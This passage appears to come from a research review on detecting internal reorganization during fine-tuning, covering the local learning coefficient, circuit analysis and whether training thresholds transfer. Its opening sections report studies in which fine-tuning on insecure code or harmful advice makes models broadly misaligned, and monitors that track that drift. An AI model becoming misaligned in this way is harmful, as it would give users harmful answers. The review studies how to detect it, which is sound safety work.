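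Schreiber and Goldstein used a significance test to find that checkpoint, the last one at which a model trained on insecure code was not detectably worse than one trained on secure code. A slow decline would also become detectable at some step, and sooner if they sampled more answers. The last safe checkpoint also varied by seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

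In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rose smoothly as the training loss fell in most of their LoRA runs. When they varied the learning-rate schedule, they found no run that fitted the harmful data equally well but stayed clearly better aligned. Misalignment could still rise suddenly during training if the loss dropped quickly.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured internal change directly by projecting a model's activations every 10 steps onto seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Under LoRA, the activations drifted for about 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, the drift had reached its full extent by step 10, the first checkpoint. Measurements every 10 steps are too far apart to show whether that change was sudden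 or fast and steady.

They then trained a monitor to predict the rate of harmful answers from this drift. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor triggered before the behavior crossed their 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The internal signal and the behavior therefore changed at about the same time, though they had trained the monitor on the behavior in other runs. Nghiem and colleagues say the monitor detects the onset of misalignment but doesn't identify the cause.

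### A test for a real transition

A convincing test needs several internal measures that could disagree. The direction of a LoRA vector and the size of its gradient reflect the same updates, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A better set would combine the effects of edges on a logit difference, a probe of the hidden states, and a property of the loss landscape such as the local learning coefficient. If a circuit reorganizes, at least the edge effects should change much faster during the transition than before or after it, and the other measures should change at about the same time.

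Checkpoints must be close enough together to show how long the change takes, ideally one per update around the suspected transition. The researcher should then repeat the run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps. If one oversized update caused the jump, the jump should break up into smaller changes. A real transition should remain a short phase of rapid change but take about twice as many updates.

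In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, then intervened on it. Strengthening the feature made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The feature could already produce harmful answers in the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. The experiments don't show whether the feature came to control the fine-tuned models' answers suddenly.

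A researcher would date a transition by running such an intervention at checkpoints before and after it. Removing the new components should have little effect before the transition and a large effect afterward. The pretrained circuit, run alone, should work before the transition and fail afterward.

Researchers can also intervene during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a LoRA experiment in which removing a persona direction throughout training cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction as a control left it at 4.4%. But in a full fine-tuning experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, with only one seed per condition, steering away from a persona direction raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.

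Finally, the transition should recur across seeds and data orders. The researcher should align the runs by when the change occurs in each, because averaging by step would blur jumps that happen at different times. A control with matched harmless data is also necessary. When Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on safe advice about extreme sports, its activations drifted 72% as far as they did with dangerous advice, but the model gave almost no harmful answers.

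## The local learning coefficient as a detector of reorganization

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's parameters can change without raising its loss. Researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint without first knowing which circuit to look for, so it is an attractive way to search for reorganization. In small models trained from scratch, it has changed as new mechanisms formed. But no published study seems to follow it through the fine-tuning of a pretrained language model and compare it with the model's circuits. The closest test used pretraining checkpoints and gave mixed results.

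### Volume and simplicity

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind.

Suppose a network's parameters $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss. Now take all the nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

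$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

With one parameter and a loss of $w^2$, the allowed settings run from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. When $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2.

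A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Two parameters can also share a single constraint. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. Steepness doesn't affect $\lambda$, since a loss of $100w^2$ gives a narrower interval than $w^2$ but the interval shrinks at the same rate. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore warn against treating the LLC as a measure of curvature.

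A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in that it takes less information to specify. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, and specifying a region half as large takes one more bit. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the excess loss.

The theory also predicts a kind of threshold in dataset size. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favors the region of parameters with the lowest value of approximately

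$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example. A simple solution can win on a small dataset even if its loss is higher, but a more complex and more accurate one eventually overtakes it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give the condition for the switch, which in terms of loss is $n/\log n = \Delta\lambda/\Delta L$. If the simpler solution has an LLC lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.01, the switch comes at about 4,200 examples.

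However, fine-tuning uses gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether this geometry also predicts the solutions gradient descent finds.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator in 2023 that uses random parameter settings near $w^*$ instead:

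$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

The expectation is an average over settings drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The product $n\beta$ determines how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly it stays near $w^*$. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the formula gives the right answers in the one-parameter cases. For a loss of $w^2$, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2; for a loss of $w^4$, they are $1/(4n\beta)$ and 1/4.

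To draw the settings, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each chain starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{h}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $h$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $h$. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their main language model, with $n\beta$ at about 22. They describe three ways for this to go wrong:

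- If $h$ is too small, the estimate doesn't settle before the chain ends.
- If the gradient term is too large, the estimate becomes unstable and can explode.
- If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain escapes to a better solution and no longer describes the original one.

Even a chain that behaves well gives an answer that depends on its settings. For a loss of $\frac12\mu w^2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature, the estimate is

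$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

The true LLC is 1/2 for any positive curvature $\mu$, but with $n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 100$, the estimate is 0.45 when $\mu = 50$ and 0.05 when $\mu = 0.5$. Estimates can therefore change between checkpoints just because the loss became steeper or flatter.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) in a transformer are accurate. They do trust how the estimates rank the heads, so a head with a higher estimate than another probably also has a higher true LLC.

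### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about three million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated its LLC throughout training and divided the run wherever the LLC curve briefly flattened. They looked for changes in the model's behavior and attention heads only after dividing the run.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
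|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams, or which token tends to follow another |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences (multigrams), using token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five random seeds. They match well-understood changes, which is good evidence that the LLC responds to new mechanisms. But the stage boundaries don't show exactly when those mechanisms began to form. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to connect in LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit.

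LM5 is harder to interpret. The method split it into further stages in three of the five seeds, but the estimates were noisy late in training and the researchers drew no conclusions from the splits. They say that their other measures may have missed real changes, and that they never claimed a complete list. That is reasonable, but it means a new LLC stage can't count as evidence of reorganization until someone finds the mechanism behind it. The number of stages also depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the use of a logarithmic time axis.

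The LLC fell during LM3, although the model was gaining previous-token heads. A falling LLC therefore doesn't mean that a model is losing a mechanism. The researchers suggest that interaction between heads might explain the fall, but they did not test this.

In a second experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Late in training, between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model's LLC fell while many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The timing resembles late reorganization, but the change was spread over 280,000 steps and the model had started from random parameters.

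### Measuring one head or one kind of text

An LLC for the whole model can miss a reorganization. If a function moves from one head to another of the same kind, the model's overall complexity may not change. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues address this by restricting the measure in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's parameters and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC calculates the loss on a dataset other than the training text. Researchers can combine the two.

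They applied these measures to the 16 heads of the same language model. The curves for different heads started out similar and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of heads the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with a low final LLC tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with a high LLC had memorized more multigrams.

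The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on general text, the ordinary measure, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. When the researchers ablated that head, the model's predictions worsened most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head partly specializing in code.

The refined LLC can register a change of function within a head, at least in a tiny model during pretraining. To isolate simple multigrams, the researchers measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict little else. From about stage LM3, the LLCs on this text fell relative to those on ordinary text. Some of the heads with the largest relative decrease had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other roles, such as induction, by the end of training.

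### Susceptibilities

A newer measure uses the same sampling to work out which tokens a component helps to predict. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) define the susceptibility of component $C$ for a token $y$ after a context $x$ as

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\Delta L_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only $C$'s parameters change, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token. If the changes that raise overall loss the most raise the loss on this token especially sharply, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that $C$ helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that $C$ hinders its prediction.

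With 16 heads, each token in context gets a list of 16 numbers. In the three-million-parameter model, the lists for different kinds of token were barely distinguishable at step 900. By the end of training, the lists for word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences had separated, with repeated sequences moving away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The method also revealed a previously unknown structure that handles runs of spaces and line breaks. The overall pattern was similar in four seeds.

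Susceptibilities could in principle show a circuit moving from one head to another, because a token's susceptibilities would shift between those heads. The signal may be weak, though, because about 95% of the variation between tokens at the end of training lay along one direction that all the heads shared, which left only a small part to distinguish one head from another.

### Reinforcement learning and grokking

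Elliott and colleagues tracked the LLC while training a network from scratch, using reinforcement learning, to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. In the run they describe in most detail, the network first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The LLC rose rapidly at the transitions between these behaviors, while regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, dropped.

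During the final phase, the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the network's behavior hardly changed. The parameters must still have been moving into regions where the loss landscape has a different shape. This could be a hidden reorganization or drift towards a flatter version of the same mechanism, and the LLC alone isn't enough to tell which.

Some work on grokking also draws on the theory. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a choice between basins of the loss landscape. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, the quantity that Bayesian inference minimizes. It analyzes the 168 modular-arithmetic runs that grokked, about a third of the total.

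### A comparison with a known circuit

The best test of the LLC as a circuit detector comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They first identified a circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers by intervening on the model, without using the loss landscape. They then measured the landscape around all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 pretraining checkpoints.

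At this scale, Langevin steps with standard sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the loss with almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore used only parameter changes that kept the predictions nearly the same.

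At the final checkpoint, their LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, for which they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Tracking changes over time was harder. Ji and colleagues calculated what the LLC estimate becomes at a high $n\beta$, where it approximately counts the directions in which the loss constrains a component. The correlation between changes in this count and changes in the effect of ablating the component was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that the circuit's components grew stronger in directions that were already constrained, which doesn't raise the count.

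This insensitivity could be useful, because a component that only grows stronger is a case of reuse, which a detector of reorganization should ignore. A component that takes on a new function should gain constrained directions, which should raise the count. But nobody has shown that this happens during fine-tuning, and given the correlation of 0.09, the count may also miss real changes of role inside the circuit.

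Simpler measures may work as well. Ji and colleagues measured how sensitive the predictions were to slightly scaling a component's output, and changes in this sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. A strong correlation is unsurprising because scaling an output is a mild form of ablation, but measuring this sensitivity is much easier than estimating an LLC. They also found that effects beyond curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the LLC estimate, so the estimate was almost entirely a summary of curvature in the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

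In Hoogland and colleagues' linear-rule model, the total curvature and the largest curvatures missed three of the four stage boundaries. These measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, whereas Ji and colleagues used the whole range of curvatures, including those in the many shallow directions. Although the two findings seem opposed, both fit the view that shallow directions carry useful information that simple curvature statistics miss.

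Measuring components one at a time also misses redundancy between them. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can partly replace one another, so ablating them together did far more damage than expected from ablating them separately. The sum of their individual curvatures correlated with the effects of the individual ablations (0.71) but not with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03). The backup name movers in GPT-2 small could cause the same problem.

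### What changes in fine-tuning

The first decision is which loss to use. The LLC describes the abilities that the model brought into fine-tuning if the loss is measured on pretraining text, and the new task if it is measured on the fine-tuning data. On the fine-tuning data, however, the LLC can fall because the model has become more confident, even if its solution is no simpler. Suppose the model chooses between two names, and $p$ is the probability of the correct one. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$. In the 100-epoch IOI run of Chhabra and colleagues, the logit difference rose from 3.55 to 26.83, which would lower this curvature from 0.027 to about $2\times10^{-12}$. Small parameter changes would then hardly affect the loss, and the estimated LLC would fall towards zero even though the original heads still accounted for nearly all of the model's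 performance on the task.

Other geometric measures also depend on the choice of data. *Less is More* (2025) tracks the local intrinsic dimension of a model's token representations, roughly the number of directions in which nearby representations vary. Fine-tuning consistently lowered this dimension only on the fine-tuning dataset.

A second difficulty is that the pretrained parameters are usually not a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, so the sampler can move downhill. If the average loss falls below $L(w^*)$, the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Hoogland and colleagues faced the same issue during pretraining and got stable estimates by making $\gamma$ large enough, though they say that explaining why this works is an open problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of any point on the training path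 as its own small Bayesian model. This gives the estimate a meaning, but the sampler can still move downhill.

Ji and colleagues have a cleaner solution, which replaces the ordinary loss with the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The measure then describes how tightly the parameters are tied to the model's current predictions, whether those are right or wrong. The new loss doesn't solve the problem of confident answers, because the curvature of the divergence contains the same factor $p(1-p)$.

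LoRA complicates the use of the LLC because many pairs of matrices $B$ and $A$ have the same product, which gives the parameters freedom unrelated to the circuit. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) shows that the geometry changes with the rank of $BA$. That rank is zero at the start of training and then rises, so the LLC could shift early in a run without any reorganization. The paper also proves that the LLC of the trained matrices depends on the frozen network around them. To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, a researcher should probably add $BA$ to the frozen weights and measure the LLC of the full weight matrix in both cases.

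The last obstacle is computing time. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to follow their main three-million-parameter run, though using fewer chains cut this to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips for later runs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) is the largest application to a fine-tuned language model. It turned Gemma 2 9B Instruct into a reward model, a model that scores answers, and used susceptibilities to find training examples that taught it to prefer long or heavily formatted answers. Reweighting the examples and retraining raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where style favored the wrong answer.

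Computing the susceptibilities for a single trained checkpoint took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Fifty checkpoints would take 100,000 hours at that rate. An LLC estimate should take less compute because it doesn't need a separate loss for every training example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet studied only the finished model, so their results don't show when its mechanisms changed.

### Testing the LLC against circuit overlap

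GPT-2 small is cheap enough for a direct test, and Chhabra and colleagues have already found training data that produce different outcomes. A researcher could compare four runs with the same learning rate and batch size:

- **Clean IOI sentences.** The original circuit grows stronger and keeps its algorithm, so this run tests whether the LLC gives false alarms.
- **Sentences ending in the repeated name.** The model switches to a different algorithm within about 3,000 updates, mostly inside the same heads.
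- **Arithmetic.** The base model probably has no good circuit for this task, so new connections are likely to form.
- **Ordinary text like that used in pretraining.** This run measures how much the LLC and the circuit change when the model learns no new task.

The researcher would estimate the LLC of every head and MLP layer at closely spaced checkpoints, using two fixed datasets, one of ordinary text and one of examples from the task. At the same checkpoints, they would measure the edge overlap between successive circuits and how well the pretrained circuit performs when run alone. They should also measure the noise in both the sampling and the circuit extraction, and use multiple seeds. They should choose the sampler settings in advance and check several nearby values.

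The run with repeated names is the most informative. If the heads and edges stay largely the same while their algorithm changes, circuit overlap may barely change. If the LLC changed sharply in that run but stayed level in the run on clean sentences, it would be picking up a change that overlap doesn't show. If it changed just as much in both runs, it would probably be responding to the model's growing confidence. The LLC would also have to detect reorganization better than the training loss, the size of the weights and ordinary curvature, since all of these are easier to measure.

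## Whether thresholds transfer across tasks, models and hyperparameters

No fixed number of steps, epochs or examples has worked as a general threshold. In small networks, researchers can often predict how a new learning rate or weight decay will move a threshold, but a new task or architecture usually requires a new measurement. The order of events transfers more often than the thresholds do, though not always.

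### Three strengths of transfer

Suppose a pretrained circuit begins to reorganize after 2,000 updates in one fine-tuning run. The claim that this threshold transfers to another run could mean any of the following:

- **Fixed transfer:** the circuit in the other run also begins to reorganize after about 2,000 updates.
- **Rescaled transfer:** the number is different, but a known quantity, such as the learning rate, converts one number into the other.
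- **Ordinal transfer:** only the order stays the same. For example, outputs change before representations in both runs, or the same task takes longer in both.

If thresholds were the same in every setting (fixed transfer), a developer could stop training at a safe step count without examining the model. If they differed by a predictable factor (rescaled transfer), the developer would need to measure one threshold carefully and calculate the other. The developer would have to know how to calculate that factor in advance, because a factor relating two thresholds can always be found once both are known. If only the order of changes stayed the same (ordinal transfer), the developer would know which change to watch for first, but not when to expect it.

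### Learning rate and weight decay

In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the time to suppress an output was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose a representation was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Strong weight decay set a third timescale, $1/(\eta\lambda)$. If the original threshold is 2,000 updates, these three clocks predict different new thresholds:

| Change in settings | Steady gradient | Accumulated noise | Weight decay |
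|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 3 | 667 | 222 | 667 |
| Weight decay × 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate × 3, weight decay ÷ 3 | 667 | 222 | 2,000 |

Tripling the learning rate alone can't distinguish a steady gradient from weight decay, but the third combination distinguishes all three. Luo and colleagues tested the first two clocks over a tenfold range of learning rates, but they studied representations rather than extracted circuits.

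The weight-decay clock has had more tests, mostly in grokking. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived it for models that are linear in their parameters. Once such a model fits its training data, some parameter directions affect only its predictions on new inputs. The training loss exerts no force along these directions, so only weight decay shrinks them. The time to shrink them from size $s$ to a small size $\epsilon$ is about

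$$T \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{s}{\epsilon},$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum, the fraction of each update that the optimizer carries over into the next.

Kim then trained a small nonlinear network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. The number of steps needed to reach 90% test accuracy was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, with a fitted exponent of 1.01, but the fit excludes runs that did not reach that accuracy in the time allowed. All the runs used the same data split and starting parameters.

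The conversion also depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. Kim's formula holds when the decay passes through the momentum. If the optimizer shrinks the parameters directly, the factor $1-\beta$ disappears, so with $\beta = 0.95$ the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$ make the clock about 20 times slower. AdamW also shrinks parameters directly, but Kim's theory does not cover optimizers that rescale each gradient as AdamW does.

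*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* suggests a weaker dependence on learning rate. Its fitted formula implies that a learning rate ten times lower makes the delay about 3.2 times as long, not ten times.

Even an exact match between the delay and the weight-decay timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ would not show that a circuit had reorganized. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features can have the same delay as models that learn new ones. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a theory in which weight decay sets the speed of feature learning, so weak weight decay would also slow a real internal change.

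### Variation between seeds

Two runs with the same settings can cross a threshold at very different times. When Ootani fine-tuned a pretrained 12,000-parameter model, the slowest of ten seeds took more than twice as long as the fastest to begin generalizing. Moving from a CPU to a GPU, which changes only the rounding errors, reversed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the total number of successes barely changed, from 86 to 85.

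Random variation between runs is easy to mistake for a threshold. Early results suggested that changing the number of processor threads cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that GPUs suppressed grokking. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many runs paired by seed. Even with ten seeds, a success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports much less variation between seeds on modular addition than on a physics task based on the Ising model of magnetism. Chen and colleagues found that the performance of larger pretrained models varied little across five seeds, but circuits could still change at different times in different runs.

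### Tasks

Chen and colleagues found that the size of a circuit change differed between attention-dominated and factual tasks, and between mastered and unmastered ones. The difference between attention-dominated and factual tasks also appeared when they trained a model to lose an ability. The circuit distance for continuing repeated patterns was 1.25 in attention components and 0.89 in MLP components, compared with 0.84 and 0.57 for biological knowledge. The factual circuit changed less in both component types, which supports ordinal transfer. These distances don't show when either circuit began to change.

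Dataset-size thresholds vary even more. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to combine facts, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This question has two hops, one for each fact the model has to look up. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the questions. They used a smaller set of facts, with 250 people and 10 relations such as "teacher", and a larger one, with 500 people and 20 relations. The table gives the smallest training set that led to at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

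| Facts | Hops | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 3 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller set | 4 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger set | 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger set | 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Neither the number of questions needed nor their share stays constant. With the next smaller dataset tested, which had 40–50% as many questions, accuracy never exceeded 13%. Training lasted 20,000 updates, except for four-hop questions on the larger set, which got 40,000. More updates therefore can't explain most of the gains from more data, but they could still move the thresholds, because models with more data also learned in fewer steps.

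When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, so the number of hops was not the main cause of the growing data requirement. The number of possible combinations of relations may be a better quantity for rescaling.

Ootani found similar differences in modular arithmetic. For $(ab+cd)$ modulo 7, the 12,000-parameter model generalized after training on 10% of the possible inputs, but modulo 10 it needed 20–40%, although both tasks had 10,000 possible inputs. On a smaller task, a larger modulus generally required more data, but this pattern did not always hold near the threshold. With 30% of the inputs, all ten runs succeeded modulo 6, but none of the ten succeeded modulo 5.

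Timing rules from pretraining don't necessarily apply to fine-tuning. In Luo and colleagues' main grammar, each higher level took about six times as long to learn as the level below it during pretraining, but only about 1.7 times as long to suppress during fine-tuning. Both learning and suppression went from the lowest level to the highest, but the later loss of representations did not follow that order.

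### Model size and architecture

*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) is the most direct test across model sizes. Ootani preregistered the study, fixing the predictions and pass criteria before running it, and compared transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. All were trained from scratch with the same data and optimizer for up to 15,000 epochs.

In one task, each of the two input numbers used its own code for the digits. When the codes matched, the median run began to generalize at epoch 700 in the smallest model, 900 in the middle one and 2,300 in the largest, only a 3.3-fold increase across a 4,000-fold range of model sizes. When the codes differed by four swaps, 7 of 12 runs succeeded in the smallest model, 2 in the middle one and none in the largest. Even with lower learning rates or three times as many epochs, at most one of 12 runs succeeded in the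 largest model.

The order did transfer across model sizes. At every size, a greater mismatch between the codes went with later generalization, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The effect of weight decay was less consistent. All runs succeeded at a weight decay of 0.1, but when it was 0.01, 10 of 12 runs succeeded in the smallest model and only one in the largest.

Ootani had also predicted that stronger decay would reduce success, as it had in the fine-tuned 12,000-parameter model, but success did not decline in the preregistered runs at strengths up to 0.3. These results may not conflict, because in the main results the fine-tuned model's success fell from 90% at a strength of 0.1 to zero at 1.0, and the preregistered runs did not test 1.0.

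One limit on test accuracy held at every size because the training data lacked necessary information. When Ootani removed every training sum that contained a particular number in one position, the model could not infer those answers. Removing one, two or three such numbers limited the best possible test accuracy to 71%, 43% or 14%, respectively, and no run significantly exceeded its limit. A pretrained language model might exceed such a limit, because it could have learned during pretraining what the fine-tuning data leave out.

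Rescaling by the size of the weights worked across related tasks but not across architectures. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes an experiment that held the weight norm at a chosen multiple, $\rho$, of the value at which the network normally generalizes. The time to generalize followed

$$T \propto e^{\alpha\rho}.$$

The same $\alpha$, about 7.5, fitted addition with four different moduli. In an attention model without normalization layers, $\alpha$ was about 15. Holding the norm 10% higher would therefore multiply the delay by about 2.1 in the first network ($e^{0.75}$) and by about 4.5 in the second ($e^{1.5}$).

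There is less evidence from pretrained models. Ou and colleagues found turning points in factual circuits that differed by only about a factor of two across four models, measured in batches. This is close to transferring at a fixed number of batches, but the turning point marks the end of rapid rewiring rather than its start.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on repeated reasoning data worked best at 8 epochs for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen3-8B, while Olmo3-7B barely improved after 16. Near-complete memorization of the training tokens was a more consistent marker of the best stopping point than the number of epochs. When Olmo3-7B trained on solutions written by Qwen3-8B, 16 epochs worked best with both 400 and 1,600 examples, so the best number of updates was four times as high for the larger dataset.

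### Optimizers and LoRA

The same learning rate can have very different effects under different optimizers. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* compares AdamW with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. All three AdamW runs generalized, while SGD was still near chance even on its training data after 20,000 steps. SGD therefore gave no threshold to compare with AdamW's, though the comparison covered only this one combination of settings.

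LoRA and full fine-tuning also need separately calibrated thresholds. In the arithmetic experiments of Wang, Hu and colleagues, circuit changes slowed over the course of training with both methods, which is ordinal transfer. But Nghiem and colleagues found that activations settled much sooner under full fine-tuning than under LoRA.

The weight-decay clock even changes its meaning, because under LoRA it would describe a return towards the pretrained model.

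### Reported thresholds

The first table covers changes measured inside the model. "No" in the last column means none of the listed studies tested that threshold in another setting.

| Study | Threshold | Measure | Setting | Tried elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Epochs 1–7 | Circuit entropy falls more slowly | New facts | Four models, epochs differ |
| Yao, Li and colleagues | About epoch 5 | Circuit properties settle | New concepts | Second training stage, different course |
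| Luo and colleagues | Steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$ | Representations deteriorate | Artificial grammar | Three learning rates, holds |
| Luo and colleagues | About 100 updates | Representations deteriorate | French removed from training | English removed, and Turkish, similar |
| Chen and colleagues | Epoch 4 | Circuit stability starts rising | Repeated patterns, Mistral-7B | No |
| Park and colleagues | Step 500 | More heads become active | RL, Llama | Qwen, absent |
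| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | 50–65% task accuracy | Fewer original heads remain | Science questions | No |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Step 60 or earlier | Activation drift ends | Harmful data | LoRA and full fine-tuning, differs |
| Rao and colleagues | Step 200 | LoRA vector turns | Risky financial advice | Later phases, absent |
| Nanda and colleagues | Steps 1,400–9,400 | New circuit takes over | Addition modulo 113 | No |
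| He, Zhang and colleagues | Steps 100,000–300,000 | Bridge entity becomes readable | Invented facts | No |
| Liu, Kitouni and colleagues | 40% of sums | Embeddings become regular | Numbers 0–9 | No |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 | LLC curve flattens | Small language model | Five seeds, same stages |
| He, Shen and colleagues | Steps 512–1,600 | Readout reorganizes | Pythia pretraining | No |

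The second table covers changes in outputs, which may have no matching change in a circuit.

| Study | Threshold | Measure | Setting | Tried elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Critical dataset size | Return to memorization | Addition modulo 113 | Other decay strengths, unchanged |
| Kumar and colleagues | About $D$ to $D^2$ examples | Generalization needs new features | Quadratic function | No |
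| Kim | Steps proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ | 90% test accuracy | Addition modulo 17 | 27 settings, holds |
| *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* | Norm of 42–67 | 90% test accuracy | Modular addition | Five moduli, norm differs |
| Ootani | 10–40% of inputs | 70% test accuracy | 12,000 parameters | Other moduli, differs |
| Ootani | Epochs 700–2,300 | 70% test accuracy | Matching digit codes | Three model sizes, differs |
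| Yao and colleagues | 20,000–2,000,000 questions | 80% test accuracy | Combining facts | Two fact sets, differs |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | 8–16 epochs | Accuracy stops rising | Reasoning traces | Three models, differs |
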